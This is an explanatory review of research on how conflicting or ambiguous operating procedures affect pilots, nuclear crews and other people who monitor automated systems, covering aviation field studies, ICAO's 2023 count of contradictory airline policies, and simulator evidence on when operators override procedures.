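# How ambiguous or conflicting procedures affect people who monitor automated systems

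## What is monitoring automation, and what should a procedure say about it?

Monitoring automation means observing an automated system and its surroundings, comparing them with what one expects, and noticing when to intervene. Airline pilots do this while the autopilot flies, control-room staff while a reactor regulates itself, and drivers while a car steers, as do people who oversee AI systems. They learn much of the job from operating procedures, which are written instructions from a manufacturer, an employer or a regulator on how to do a task and who does it. Some of these instructions are unclear, and some conflict with each other.

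An airline's manual might ask pilots to practise manual flying in one paragraph and to use the maximum level of automation in another. On a clear afternoon with little traffic, a pilot could switch off the autopilot for the descent, but she would be following one paragraph and breaking the other. Her choice also changes what her colleague has to monitor. If she flies by hand, he has to check her flying. If the autopilot flies, both pilots have to check the autopilot, which means looking at different things. The conflict about how to fly therefore also makes it unclear what the pilots should monitor.

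### How an operator becomes a supervisor

A simple turn shows how automation changes the pilot's task. A pilot turning by hand starts to level the wings shortly before the aircraft reaches its new heading. *On the Design of Flight-Deck Procedures* (Degani and Wiener, 1994) gives the rule of thumb that the pilot should lead the heading by half the angle of bank. In a right turn to 090 at 10 degrees of bank, she starts to level the wings at 085. With the autopilot on, she dials in 090 and the software carries out this procedure for her. She then has to know roughly what the software will do and notice if it does something else.

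*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) describes the same shift in general terms: many operators who once took an active part in a task now passively monitor a machine that does it. Researchers call the new job supervisory control, and *A Model of Monitoring as Sensemaking* treats monitoring as a critical part of it.

Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020), in *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, conclude that automation "increases the need to monitor". To find out what an autopilot is doing, a pilot has to combine indications from several parts of the cockpit and know how the current mode behaves. Some of the relevant information does not appear on any display.

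Degani and Wiener describe a case of this kind. Two radio beams guide an aircraft to the runway, one for direction and one for height. If the crew selects the autopilot's approach mode too early, the autopilot can lock on to the height beam alone. The aircraft then descends, but not towards the runway, and the crew's only cue is a symbol that stays white when it should have turned green. One airline therefore forbade pilots to select the mode until the pointers for both beams had appeared. The automation had removed one procedure but made another necessary, which consists mostly of watching the instruments.

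Airlines divide cockpit work between a pilot flying, who controls the flight path, and a pilot monitoring, who checks it and handles supporting tasks. The names are slightly misleading because both pilots monitor. In *Enhancing Pilot Monitoring* (2024), the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) therefore separates monitoring as a role from monitoring as a task, and assigns the task to both pilots.

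### The steps of monitoring

Mumaw and colleagues give the fullest account of the task in NASA technical memorandum 20210000047, written under a contract with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Their model of how skilled pilots work draws on interviews with pilots, accident cases and earlier research, not on an experiment. They present monitoring as a cycle of roughly five steps, in which each observation updates the pilot's understanding and so changes what she looks for next.

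The pilot first has to know what to expect. Mumaw and colleagues distinguish a mental model, which is general knowledge of how a system such as an autopilot behaves, from a situation model, which is the pilot's picture of this flight now and over the next few minutes. The situation model supplies the values she expects to find. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA, 2013) gives similar weight to what it calls intent, meaning the predicted flight path and the anticipated behaviour of the systems and the crew.

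She then uses that expectation to decide where to look. An aircraft needs more thrust to hold its speed in a climb, so a pilot who understands this checks thrust and airspeed as well as altitude. Looking in a fixed order seems to matter less than one might think. In the eye-tracking studies that Mumaw and colleagues reviewed, researchers had found a few recognisable patterns among the basic instruments during manual approaches, but no meaningful pattern across the whole flight deck.

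A person monitoring an automated system has to compare what she sees with what she expected, and she can look straight at a wrong value and miss it. The crew of Spanair flight 5022 used the right checklist before take-off but did not notice that the wing flaps were in the wrong position, and the aircraft crashed shortly after it left the ground.

When a value differs, she has to judge whether the difference matters. Airspeed always varies a little around its target, and part of the skill is telling this normal variation from a deviation that will not correct itself. Sometimes she has to revise her whole understanding of the situation, for example when she realises that the speed keeps falling because the automatic throttle has left the mode that controls speed.

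Intervention comes last. The pilot monitoring usually starts with a spoken call to the pilot flying, and acts if the call has no effect. IFALPA describes an approach in icing conditions with a tailwind, in which the aircraft was not slowing down as usual. The pilot monitoring was worried but got stuck trying to understand the problem, and spoke up too late to save the landing attempt. Two people can also intervene against each other. In the Flash Airlines crash of 2004, both pilots were trying to control the aircraft as it dived into the sea.

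An outsider often sees only the end of this chain. Mumaw and colleagues note that when the pilot monitoring makes no call, he may have missed the deviation, or he may have noticed it and kept quiet. The remedy depends on which step failed, and that has to be inferred because a count of missing calls doesn't show it.

### What a procedure has to settle

Degani and Wiener, who observed crews at work and interviewed pilots and airline managers, say a procedure exists to specify six things unambiguously: what the task is, when to do it, who does it, how, in what sequence, and what feedback shows that it has worked. This list suits a task like lowering the landing gear, which has a beginning and an end, and an indicator light to confirm it. Procedures for monitoring have to answer somewhat different questions, because monitoring has no natural end and may leave no trace when it goes well.

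| Step | What the procedure has to settle | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Know what to expect | What to watch | The pointers for both radio beams, before arming approach mode |
| Look | How often, and who | One pilot always stays with the flight path; a pilot who turns to a long task announces it |
| Compare | Against which value | The altitude that air traffic control has assigned |
| Judge | What counts as a deviation | A tailwind above the aircraft's limit |
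| Intervene | Who may act, and how | Below an agreed height, the pilot monitoring calls for the crew to abandon the landing |
| Any step | Which instruction wins in a conflict | Watching the flight path comes before paperwork |

The ranking of paperwork is an invented example. The other answers follow practices that Degani and Wiener, Mumaw and colleagues, or IFALPA describe.

How often to look is probably the hardest of these to write down. FAA guidance quoted by Mumaw and colleagues makes the pilot monitoring responsible for watching the flight path "at all times". That pilot also talks to air traffic control and the cabin crew, runs checklists and updates the flight computer. Mumaw and colleagues cite psychological research in which people's performance on a sustained-attention task declined in as little as 15 minutes. They conclude that no pilot can keep full attention on the flight path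 through a whole duty period, and that urging pilots to stay vigilant will not help. They do not criticize the FAA's wording on these grounds, but it is hard to see how anyone could follow it literally, and it gives no guidance on when a pilot who has to look away can do so with the least risk.

Deviations are easier to define, at least when the crew can anticipate them. IFALPA describes pilots who expected a shifting wind at their destination and agreed beforehand on a value, visible on the navigation display, at which the pilot monitoring would call for them to abandon the landing. When the wind shifted, the pilot monitoring announced the change, and the pilot flying kept the aircraft within limits. The agreed value let the pilot monitoring rely more on reading the display and less on judgement. This is a single anecdote from a training leaflet, so it illustrates the idea but does not test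 it.

Even a precise limit does not ensure that anyone checks whether the crew follows it. Degani and Wiener reprint a captain's report to NASA's confidential reporting system about an approach to San Francisco. His airline explicitly forbade pilots to select an altitude below 1,500 feet above the ground in a certain descent mode. The first officer did so anyway while the captain was looking down to change a radio frequency, so for a few moments nobody was monitoring the first officer's selection. The captain looked up to find the aircraft below its proper path and losing speed, and had the first officer change the mode.

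To resolve conflicts between instructions, Degani and Wiener recommend that an airline write down its philosophy of operation, derive policies from it, and derive procedures from the policies. They expect this structure to make contradictions easy to spot, but they offer this as a hypothesis and do not test it. Their example of a written philosophy is a one-page statement from Delta Air Lines, which required pilots to be proficient at every level of automation and let them choose which level to use. A statement like that would allow the pilot with the two conflicting paragraphs to fly by hand.

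Procedures may also be too precise. One large American airline tried to prescribe exactly how pilots of its newer Boeing 737s should fly their descents. The pilots did not comply, and the airline quietly dropped the project. Degani and Wiener think this happened because the autopilot offered at least five ways to change altitude, and the best one depended on the circumstances. They advise against rigid procedures for many tasks that involve automation. Their advice seems right for choosing an autopilot mode, but it is less persuasive for deciding who watches the flight path, because two pilots with different personal styles can easily leave that job to each other.

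### Five kinds of faulty instruction

Instructions can fail the people who rely on them in at least five ways:

- Contradiction within a document: an airline asks for manual practice in one paragraph of its manual and for maximum automation in another.
- Contradiction between documents: a marketing policy puts the captain at the cabin door to say goodbye, while a checklist for the same minutes needs both pilots.
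- Undefined terms: the pilot monitoring "intervenes if necessary", and nobody has written down what makes it necessary.
- Silence: a United Airlines captain who had lost all hydraulic power asked for the procedure, and his flight engineer replied, "There is none."
- A written rule at odds with what the organisation rewards: an airline leaves the level of automation to its crews, and some of its examiners still grade them on using as much as possible.

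Procedures conflict when instructions in force at the same time cannot all be followed in some situation, whether they are in one document or two. A procedure is ambiguous when a competent reader can reasonably interpret it in more than one way, as when a term is undefined. A procedural gap is the absence of an instruction.

The line between ambiguity and contradiction is not always sharp. If "maximum level of automation" means the highest level that suits the situation, the pilot may fly by hand on a quiet afternoon, and the apparent contradiction in her manual is only an ambiguity. Any count of conflicts in manuals therefore depends on how charitably one reads them.

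Airlines can sometimes resolve a contradiction by rewriting one side of it. The airline with the marketing policy changed its procedure so that the first officer did most of the checklist alone. This resolved the conflict, but it meant that two pilots no longer ran most of the checklist together, as they normally would have.

A gap between rules and rewards is harder to find, because there may be nothing wrong with any of the documents. Degani and Wiener found one by interviewing pilots. The airline had first wanted crews to fly its automated aircraft much like an older jet, using few of the advanced features. New managers then wanted as much automation as possible. The company later took a more liberal view, but told only some crews, and informally. Many pilots said they regularly used semi-automatic modes in descents and switched to fuller automation when an examiner came aboard. "Why argue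 and get into long discussions", one captain explained. These are pilots' own accounts, and Degani and Wiener do not report how often this happened.

### Complacency, bias and unclear roles

Four terms describe what can go wrong on the human side, and writers on automation do not always keep them apart.

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less often than the situation requires, and so missing its failures or noticing them late. Merritt and colleagues find three elements in most definitions: a person monitors an automated system, checks it less than some norm demands, and performs worse as a result. Researchers disagree about the norm. Some infer complacency only when the operator has made an error, which Merritt and colleagues consider somewhat circular because the supposed effect becomes part of the definition. Others compare the operator's rate of checking with an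 optimal rate. This avoids the circularity but requires knowing the optimal rate, which operators can't get from a procedure that gives no guidance on how often to check.

Automation bias means following an automated recommendation, or failing to act because there was none, when other available information shows that this is wrong. A complacent pilot checks the instruments too seldom, whereas a biased pilot may check them all, see that two disagree with the flight computer, and still follow the computer. The two problems overlap in practice. Merritt and colleagues, for example, count over-reliance on a flawed system among the failures that come from complacency.

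Role ambiguity and role conflict come from the job, so even an attentive person can experience both. Role ambiguity is a lack of clear information about what one's job requires. Role conflict is when one person faces demands that cannot all be met together. Suppose air traffic control changes the route during a descent, and the pilot monitoring has to reprogram the flight computer. If neither pilot knows who should watch the altitude in the meantime, their roles are ambiguous, and a sentence in the manual might fix this. If the manual requires the pilot monitoring to watch the altitude and program the computer at the same time, he knows what the airline wants but cannot do both. More information will not help him, so someone has to remove or postpone one of the duties.

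From outside, all of this can look like complacency, though Wiener questioned in 1981 whether that word had any real meaning. An accident that Mumaw and colleagues discuss helps explain his doubt. In 2009, as Turkish Airlines flight 1951 approached the runway, a faulty radio altimeter led the automation to behave in a way the crew did not expect. While the pilots ran the landing checklist and tried to make sense of two contradictory speedbrake indications, the airspeed fell below its target, and the aircraft crashed, killing nine people. The crew fit the definition of complacency because they checked their speed less often than the situation required, but they were busy with other tasks. Mumaw and colleagues attribute the lapse to distraction and, in part, to the crew's limited understanding of the autopilot.

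## How often do operating manuals conflict about automation?

In the most directly relevant count, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) found contradictory language in 18 of 40 excerpts from airline policies. ICAO is the United Nations agency that sets standards for international flying, and its Personnel Training and Licensing Panel reported the count in the *Automation Study Report* of November 2023.

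The study grew out of a concern about manual flying. A working paper for ICAO's Assembly argued that pilots need manual skills to take over when automated systems do not work as intended, and that differences in pilots' training and experience around the world might complicate this. It called on ICAO to examine the training systems and operational policies of a "representative sample" of member states, to find out how far pilots depend on automation and how to keep them able to fly by hand. The panel therefore probably had more than monitoring in mind when it read the policies, but several of its counts concern monitoring.

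| Feature of the excerpt | Number out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Contains contradictory language | 18 |
| Addresses pilot monitoring | 17 |
| Stresses monitoring when automation is in use | 12 |
| Refers to levels of automation without defining them | 15 |
| Guides the decision to disengage automation when the trajectory is in doubt | 0 |

The numbers add up to more than 40, so some excerpts must have had more than one of these features.

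For someone monitoring an autopilot, the count of zero may matter more than the count of 18, because none of the excerpts helps a pilot decide when to disconnect. A pilot who no longer understands where the automation is taking the aircraft can leave it on while she works out why, change to a simpler mode, or disconnect it and fly by hand.

Degani and Wiener reprint a crew's report to NASA's confidential reporting system in which two pilots lost time over how to program a descent. Air traffic control had told them to descend to 27,000 feet by a certain point. The captain wanted to make the flight computer start the descent early by falsely entering that the anti-ice system would be on. The first officer wanted to enter a crossing point five miles before the real one. Both had learned to use the onboard systems as fully as possible, and they spent so long programming that they started down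 late, in simpler autopilot modes. They crossed the point perhaps 250 to 500 feet too high. The report also mentions a minor personality clash, so the lack of a rule was not the only possible cause. Still, either pilot would have had a reason to stop programming if a procedure had told them to start down in a basic mode when the computer was not ready by a given distance.

### The highest appropriate level

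Some wording in automation policies is ambiguous even where nothing contradicts it. For example, an instruction to use the "highest level of automation appropriate for the task" can reasonably be read in different ways. A pilot who emphasizes "highest" will leave the autopilot and the flight computer on unless something rules them out, while one who emphasizes "appropriate" may fly an approach by hand in clear weather.

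The word "level" is no clearer, because pilots can switch on several of the automatic systems separately, and the combinations don't all rank in order from manual flight to full automation. If one pilot lets the autopilot steer while she works the throttles herself, and another steers by hand while an automatic throttle holds the speed, it is hard to say which of them is using the higher level. A vice-president at one of the airlines that Degani and Wiener visited spoke of many "detents", or notches, between manual and fully automated flight. An airline can define its levels by listing which systems are on at each one, but 15 of ICAO's excerpts used the term without a definition.

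This matters for monitoring because the choice of automation can change which pilot does a task. Traditionally, the pilot monitoring set the target altitude in a window on the autopilot panel. Degani and Wiener found that several fleets with computerised cockpits had changed this rule so that the pilot flying set the altitude when the autopilot was on. They did so because the autopilot would not cross the value in the window, and the airlines did not want to divide control of the flight path between two people. Under such a rule, a pilot who disconnects the autopilot partway through a descent may also hand her colleague the job of setting the altitude, and then have to check his setting.

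Airlines also disagreed about which altitude pilots should set in the window. One airline had pilots set the most restrictive altitude, so that the autopilot would level off there if the computer-managed descent failed. Others had them set the lowest restriction in a stepped descent. Either rule works, but a pilot who changed airlines could mistake a correct setting for an error.

### What 18 out of 40 can tell us

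The panel found contradictions in 18 of the 40 excerpts, or 45 per cent, but the sample is too small to give a precise figure for all airlines. Even if the panel had drawn the excerpts at random from all such policies, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the share with contradictions would run from about 31 to 60 per cent. The panel found no guidance on disengaging automation, but the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 9 per cent for the share of policies that include it. The uncertainty is larger if airlines or regulators chose which passages to supply. ICAO has more than 190 member states, many of them with several airlines, so 40 excerpts could give only a rough picture of policies worldwide.

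The figure of 18 is also uncertain because it comes from excerpts rather than whole manuals. It may be too high, because a passage can look contradictory when the definition that would resolve it is on another page. It may also be too low, because a single excerpt can't reveal a contradiction between an airline's operations manual and its training manual. Similarly, some of the 23 excerpts that did not address monitoring may come from manuals with a whole chapter on it.

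The panel also did not measure how pilots monitored. Its counts describe only texts, so they don't show whether crews with contradictory policies watched their instruments less well than other crews, or even noticed the contradictions.

### How contradictions get into a manual

The ICAO figures do not show how an airline comes to publish conflicting instructions. Degani and Wiener's field study is much older, but it is more useful here because they watched airlines at work. They visited three major US airlines that had expressed an interest in procedure design. At each, they interviewed managers, starting with the vice-president for flight operations, and between nine and twelve pilots. They asked both groups the same questions to see whether managers and pilots agreed on how the airline wanted its aircraft flown. They also attended meetings where managers changed procedures, and spent about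 400 hours watching crews from the cockpit's spare seat on more than 200 flights.

The study did not count contradictions, and it acknowledges that it has not "proven" the case for its approach. It is therefore good evidence that certain kinds of conflict occur, but weak evidence of how common they are.

Degani and Wiener organise what they saw into four levels. Philosophy is management's general view of how to run the airline's flying, for example that automation is just another tool to help the pilot. A policy applies this view to a broad area, perhaps by leaving the use of automation to the crew. A procedure applies the policy to a task, so that before an approach the crew first decides how much automation to use and then sets up the cockpit to match. Practice is what the crew actually does. Degani and Wiener added practice to the first three levels when they realised they had neglected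 the pilots. They use the Greek letter delta for the difference between procedure and practice, but do not try to calculate it. The difference grows when crews depart further from a procedure or do so more often.

Conflicts can arise wherever one level changes and the next does not. At the airline that had changed its automation philosophy twice, some examiners still graded pilots by the old philosophy.

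Degani and Wiener found that the three large airlines they studied mostly adapted manufacturers' procedures rather than copying them, so copied text is probably not the source of many conflicts in these airlines' manuals. When asked why they did not simply accept the manufacturer's procedures, managers always answered, "they design and build airplanes, we fly passengers." Two airlines' checklists for the Boeing 757 looked quite different. However, most airlines adopted the manufacturer's abnormal and emergency procedures, changing only the spoken calls and the division of tasks between the pilots. Smaller airlines may copy more because they have fewer people to write procedures, but the study did not cover them.

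Trouble arose where an airline could not easily edit the manufacturer's electronic checklists, as was the case on three aircraft types. On one of them, a crew that lost an engine at low altitude and followed the electronic checklist step by step would switch off various equipment and then switch much of it on again. The airline wrote a short paper checklist to avoid this, which left its pilots with two different sets of steps for the same emergency, though its instructions said when to call for the short one.

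A clearer case of procedures that weren't adapted to the equipment occurred on the space shuttle Endeavour. Its crew could not get power to the cradle holding a satellite they were trying to deploy. NASA had given Endeavour the same checklists as its other three orbiters, although Endeavour was wired differently.

Other conflicts arose because departments wrote sensible rules separately. One airline required pilots to check the aircraft's log book for unresolved maintenance problems before they touched any switch. But under the maintenance department's procedures, the log book reached the aircraft only five minutes before departure at some remote airports, so pilots there could not follow the rule and also prepare the cockpit in time. Degani and Wiener were astonished at how many kinds of event could lead an airline to revise a procedure, and they list 17, including labour relations and marketing.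 One airline had a rule for setting the limit on how steeply the autopilot banks. Its pilots believed that the rule changed whenever someone new was appointed to flight management. The airline eventually dropped the rule and left the setting to the pilots.

Pilots can also keep following an old procedure out of habit after the manual has changed. A captain complained to NASA's reporting system that his airline had made several major checklist changes in two years without consulting its pilots. He had flown with 20 to 30 first officers under the latest version and estimated that they completed all the checklists correctly about 30 to 40 per cent of the time. In tight situations, he wrote, crews sometimes reverted to calls from the earlier procedures. The figures are one unhappy pilot's estimate, but his report suggests how a crew can end up using two versions of a procedure when only one is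 officially in force.

Mergers make this harder because the new owner acquires another airline's aircraft, pilots and manuals. Northwest Airlines had flown almost no two-pilot aircraft for over two decades when it bought Republic in 1986 and became the owner of the world's largest fleet of DC-9s. When Delta took over Pan American's shuttle service, its pilots received a 135-page addendum on the differences between aircraft and about 100 replacement pages for the normal procedures, all within a few days. Degani and Wiener do not say that these pages contradicted each other, but an error could easily have gone unnoticed.

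An airline with a mixed fleet can write separate procedures for each aircraft type, but then its pilots have to remember which rules apply when they change aircraft. A single procedure for all types will suit some of them badly. On a flight of about 50 minutes in a twin-engined jet, Degani and Wiener watched a first officer use the checklist only once, after starting the engines. Many of its items were there to match the checklists of the airline's large long-haul aircraft.

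Rules can also conflict when they come from different organisations. A controller once directed a small jet to start its take-off partway along the runway, which the airline's policy forbade. The controller did not know about the policy and thought the crew was being uncooperative, which led to a long delay. A conflict between a controller's instruction and a collision avoidance system contributed to the mid-air collision at Überlingen in 2002.

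Few of these examples are directly about monitoring. Instructions on monitoring could plausibly become inconsistent in the same ways, since the same managers write and revise them under the same pressures, but the field study does not measure this.

### Evidence from accidents and incidents

Accident records give only limited evidence of whether faulty procedures matter in flight. Degani and Wiener cite a 1987 study by Lautman and Gallimore of 93 accidents in which an aircraft was lost. Deviation from basic operational procedures was the leading crew-related factor, at 33 per cent, followed by inadequate cross-checking by the second crew member, at 26 per cent. Degani and Wiener think the first category may be misleading because it does not show whether the procedures were consistent or suited to the conditions. For example, a pilot given two incompatible rules has to deviate from one of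 them.

They add that deviation from procedures also ranks highest among crew or operator errors in statistics from shipping and nuclear power. These statistics, too, record what people did and don't measure how often the instructions on a ship or in a reactor control room contradict one another.

PARC/CAST (2013) drew on more kinds of evidence: accidents, major incidents, pilots' reports to NASA and records from observers on ordinary flights. A US aviation rulemaking committee and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team had set up the working group that produced it, with members from the FAA, airlines, a pilots' union, universities and manufacturers including Airbus and Boeing. The report has 29 findings and 18 recommendations on how crews manage the flight path, and ICAO's panel quotes it. One of the categories in its analysis was inadequate policies and procedures.

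The PARC/CAST and ICAO panel figures are hard to compare because the two groups used different methods. PARC/CAST mostly started from events and looked for what had contributed to them, so it would usually find a badly written policy only if something had gone wrong. The ICAO panel could find a contradiction in a policy that had never caused an incident. PARC/CAST's percentage of events and the ICAO panel's percentage of excerpts can therefore differ widely and both be correct.

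PARC/CAST also described commercial aviation as the safest transport system in the world, with the lowest accident rate in its history. If contradictory policies were about as common then as in ICAO's excerpts ten years later, airlines were flying very safely in spite of them. Most of the contradictions may be trivial, or pilots may be good at working around them, but the accident rate alone can't show which.

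### Has ICAO changed its guidance?

ICAO knew of Degani and Wiener's remedy, a written philosophy, long before the 2023 study. Wiener had advised the group that helped produce ICAO's Circular 234, an early digest on cockpit automation, and its appendices include one operator's proposed automation philosophy as an example. Airlines have thus had a model for decades. The contradictions in the 18 excerpts might mean that the airlines concerned never adopted such a philosophy, or that having one prevents fewer contradictions than Degani and Wiener hoped. Finding out would require comparing the manuals of airlines that have a written philosophy with those of airlines that don't.

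It is unclear whether the 2023 study has led ICAO to change its rules or guidance. IFATCA (2025), the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, says that ICAO's Air Navigation Commission reviewed the report of the panel's fourth meeting at its April to June 2024 session. Such a review does not in itself change what airlines must write in their manuals.

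## What do operators do when instructions conflict?

Operators respond to conflicting or unclear instructions in several ways, and the same crew may override one step and obey the next. For example, a pilot's manual may call for hand-flying practice in one paragraph and maximum automation in another. She can follow the most recent or most forceful instruction, perhaps a memo from the chief pilot. She can do what the examiners grade, or what her colleagues do. She can also decide for herself which rule suits the flight, or leave the autopilot on and wait until the conflict is resolved.

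The evidence for these responses is uneven. Researchers have watched nuclear crews wait or use their own judgement in simulated emergencies. The evidence on enforcement and on copying colleagues comes mostly from interviews and fieldwork, and there is very little on following the latest instruction.

### Waiting for an explicit limit

*An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* (Roth, Mumaw and Lewis, 1994) studied crews from two nuclear plants for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Up to 11 crews from each plant went through two emergencies in a training simulator, which gave 38 cases to analyse. Nuclear crews follow detailed written procedures in an emergency. The researchers wanted to know whether crews still had to think for themselves, so they chose emergencies that the procedures did not fully cover.

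In one of these, the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor, lose their water supply. The crew has to restore it or cool the reactor another way. The researchers added a leaking relief valve in the reactor's own cooling circuit, and the procedure gave no guidance on the leak. Emergency pumps could replace the lost water, but starting them might delay the recovery of the steam generators.

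The procedure had the crew block the automatic start of these pumps. It included a caution that a manual start "may be required if conditions degrade". Roth and colleagues took this to mean that crews could start the pumps at their own discretion, but six of the eight crews at the first plant said afterwards that they thought they had to wait until they met an explicit criterion, such as a water level below 40 per cent in the reactor vessel. Only one crew decided to start the pumps, and its technical adviser recommended waiting.

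One supervisor looked for a step that would let him leave the procedure and found none. By then the vessel level was down to about 80 per cent. He told his crew that they had a problem but that it was "not yet critical", asked whether they agreed, and kept trying to restore the water supply.

The exercises ended well before the level reached 40 per cent, so nobody knows whether the crews would have waited that long. The vague wording may not have been the only cause, since only four of the eight crews read the caution aloud and some of the others may have overlooked it. But when the instructor raised the caution in the debriefing, the crews still did not believe it applied.

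At the second plant, nine of ten crews read the caution aloud in a variant of the same emergency. Some considered starting the pumps once the level in the pressuriser, the tank that controls the circuit's pressure, fell below 17 per cent. Roth and colleagues suggest that the phrase "conditions degrade" may need clarifying. Both plants used this phrase, so the wording alone can't explain why their crews interpreted it differently. The two exercises were not identical, but the crews probably relied partly on training or local custom to decide what the phrase meant.

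### Overriding a step that does not fit

The crews at the second plant restored the water supply and then had to return to the general procedure for a reactor shutdown. Some of its steps no longer suited the situation. A background document for the procedures addressed this possibility and called for operators to use judgement, but a crew that followed the steps literally would have cut off the water it had just restored.

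| Instruction | Crews that faced it | What they did | Was the instruction right for the situation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the valves that feed the steam generators | 8 | All left the valves open | No |
| Start the emergency pumps if pressure is below 1,830 pounds per square inch | 7 | All decided against it | No for five crews; yes for two, which had a leak |
| Start the emergency pumps if the pressuriser level is below 4 per cent | 5 | Three decided against it, one started the pumps, and one never considered it | No, because none of the five had a leak |

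The crews found it easy to ignore the instruction about the valves because they had recently opened them on purpose. The pressure limit was harder to ignore, because the pressure could have fallen from a leak or because the crew's own actions had cooled the reactor. Many of the crews that correctly left the pumps off looked for other signs of a leak and discussed what the pumps would do. They also usually sought agreement before departing from the procedure. One supervisor accepted his adviser's view that the pumps would not help, but added that "by the letter of the law I don't want to get in trouble here". He had an operator watch the pressuriser level, which recovered.

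Two of the seven crews that overrode the pressure limit were wrong to do so. One of them later reached a different limit, for how close the cooling water was to boiling, and followed the instruction to start the pumps. That fixed limit corrected the crew's error of judgement. In the other crew, everyone except the supervisor knew the scenario in advance and gave him readings without interpreting them. When the exercise ended, he still had not noticed that he had passed the boiling limit.

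Operators also used their judgement to catch errors, both in how they followed the procedures and in the procedures themselves. Three of 20 crews missed an instruction to switch to another procedure. All three noticed within two steps, when they came to an action they knew was wrong for the situation. In a separate emergency, an error in the wording of one step pointed a crew towards the procedure for a ruptured steam generator tube. An operator knew that the absence of radiation alarms did not indicate a rupture. He checked with the shift supervisor, and the crew did not enter that procedure.

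These crews were on camera during scheduled training, so they may have discussed their decisions more carefully than they would at work. They may also have been more reluctant to break a rule.

### Following the latest demand

Pilots often have to choose between reasonable instructions that arrive at the same time. A team that included Barshi, of NASA's Ames Research Center, observed flights at two major airlines, read the airlines' written guidance and analysed incident reports. Pilots frequently had to interrupt one task for another or postpone part of one, and the written procedures gave them little guidance on how to do this.

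In *Flight Crew Task Management in Non-Normal Situations*, Schutte and Trujillo identified four ways pilots decided what to do first when something went wrong. Some followed the written procedure, and some dealt with whatever seemed most serious. Others used the standard order of priorities in aviation, which is to fly the aircraft, navigate, communicate and then manage the systems. The rest responded to events and interruptions as they came. This last strategy is the closest any of these studies comes to showing that people follow the most recent instruction, though an interruption is often not an instruction.

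Pilots still use some of these strategies. Lubold, Finseth and colleagues interviewed 61 pilots, instructors and other aviation staff for *Flight Crew Task Management* (2024), a study that Honeywell carried out for the FAA. Twenty-one of them discussed the standard order of priorities, and they overwhelmingly approved of it. Twelve described dealing with the most severe threat first.

Pilots are taught to fly the aircraft first, navigate second and communicate third. This order settles some conflicts between instructions. If a pilot has to answer air traffic control and correct the altitude at the same moment, she corrects the altitude first. The order does not help her choose between an instruction to practice flying by hand and an instruction to use as much automation as possible, because both are about how to fly the aircraft.

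The interviewees generally thought that procedures helped them share out tasks and understand each other, but they described some that got in the way. Two said that their airlines had policies for restarting a checklist after an interruption, but that pilots didn't always do so because it took extra time. Another complained about required spoken calls. When two events trigger calls at once, he said, the pilots can talk over each other, and working out when to speak takes attention from controlling the aircraft.

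One interviewee thought a procedure might help pilots handle interruptions in normal operations, but he knew of no policy on them. Ground staff, flight attendants and maintenance workers often interrupt pilots preparing for departure. Pilots develop their own methods for handling these interruptions, and they can forget a task in the process.

Lubold and colleagues recruited interviewees through social media, personal contacts and referrals, and most of them flew for US airlines. The interviews covered managing tasks in general rather than conflicting instructions. If two or three interviewees reported a problem, then, some pilots have it, but the interviews can't show how many.

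### Following the rule that someone enforces

Some of the same interviewees described a conflict between a written rule and the way an airline applies it. Airlines have procedures that let a tired pilot report fatigue and take time to recover. Interviewees called the reporting process onerous and doubted that the policies kept tired pilots from flying. One said the duty pilot sometimes asked, "well are you really tired?" This interviewee thought it was easier to fly anyway, "which is what most people do". That is his impression, and the study did not measure how many pilots fly tired.

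Another interviewee's airline handled a different decision better, because by his account it treated pilots in line with its policy. Pilots who were unhappy with a landing approach could abandon it without blame, and the interviewee was confident that nobody would "hassle" him for doing so.

Some pilots in Degani and Wiener's study also adjusted to enforcement, switching to fuller automation when an examiner came aboard. Such behaviour makes monitoring harder to study, because examiners may not see how crews work on ordinary flights. An airline that relied on its examiners' reports could wrongly conclude that its crews all followed the same instruction.

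### Copying colleagues

New staff learn from colleagues as well as from the manual, and colleagues can teach methods that differ from it. *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (Dekker, 2003) draws on earlier studies to describe this in aircraft maintenance. A mechanic may have half an hour to prepare an aircraft with many faults for its next flight, without the right parts or tools. Mechanics develop ways to get such jobs done, teach them to each other and record them in unofficial documents. They regard this as a sign of skill, though an outsider would see routine rule-breaking.

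Supervisors may not know that mechanics depart from procedures. They take a mechanic's signature on a job to mean that he followed the procedure, when he means that he finished the job despite the obstacles. As long as the aircraft fly safely, supervisors have little reason to ask. Dekker adds that successful shortcuts can become the norm, and the next small departure then seems just as harmless.

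This evidence is about maintenance, and none of the studies Dekker describes measured how often people looked at their instruments, so applying it to monitoring is an inference. For example, a pilot who sees experienced captains read paperwork during a climb might well conclude that the rule to watch the flight path "at all times" allows it.

### Blame for adapting and for failing to adapt

Dekker's main argument is that operators can be blamed whether they keep to a procedure that no longer fits or change it. They have to choose before they know how things will turn out, and if the outcome is bad, others blame them either for being inflexible or for breaking the procedure.

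Dekker's example is the airliner that crashed near Halifax, Nova Scotia, in 1998, killing all 229 people on board. The pilots smelled burning and then saw smoke. The co-pilot wanted to descend quickly and suggested dumping fuel early, so that the aircraft would be light enough to land. The captain told him not to descend too fast, wanted to work through the checklists for smoke and fire, and put off the decision about the fuel. The fire spread until the crew lost control. Dekker takes this account from a newspaper article, and he does not claim that a faster descent would have saved the aircraft. The pilots didn't know how bad the fire was or how much time they had.

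Organisations often respond to an accident by demanding stricter compliance. Dekker thinks this can make the problem worse, because people who fear punishment will want more evidence before they depart from a procedure. Gathering that evidence takes time, which may be short when a departure is needed. He also expects more failed improvisations if an organisation gives people more freedom without training them to use it. He recommends that organisations find out why practice differs from procedure and teach people to judge when and how to adapt procedures.

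The nuclear exercises show how a policy that prevents one kind of error can cause another. If the second plant had strictly forbidden crews to override the pressure limit, the two crews with a leak would have started the pumps, as they should have. The other five would have started them unnecessarily and might have lost the water supply again. Seven cases in a scenario that researchers designed to be difficult can't show which error is more common in real emergencies.

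Dekker also objects to the usual evidence for strict compliance. Investigators study accidents and find that crews deviated from procedures, as Lautman and Gallimore did in 1987. But safe flights may contain just as many deviations, and researchers can't find out by studying only accidents. This objection is good, though it does not show that deviations are harmless.

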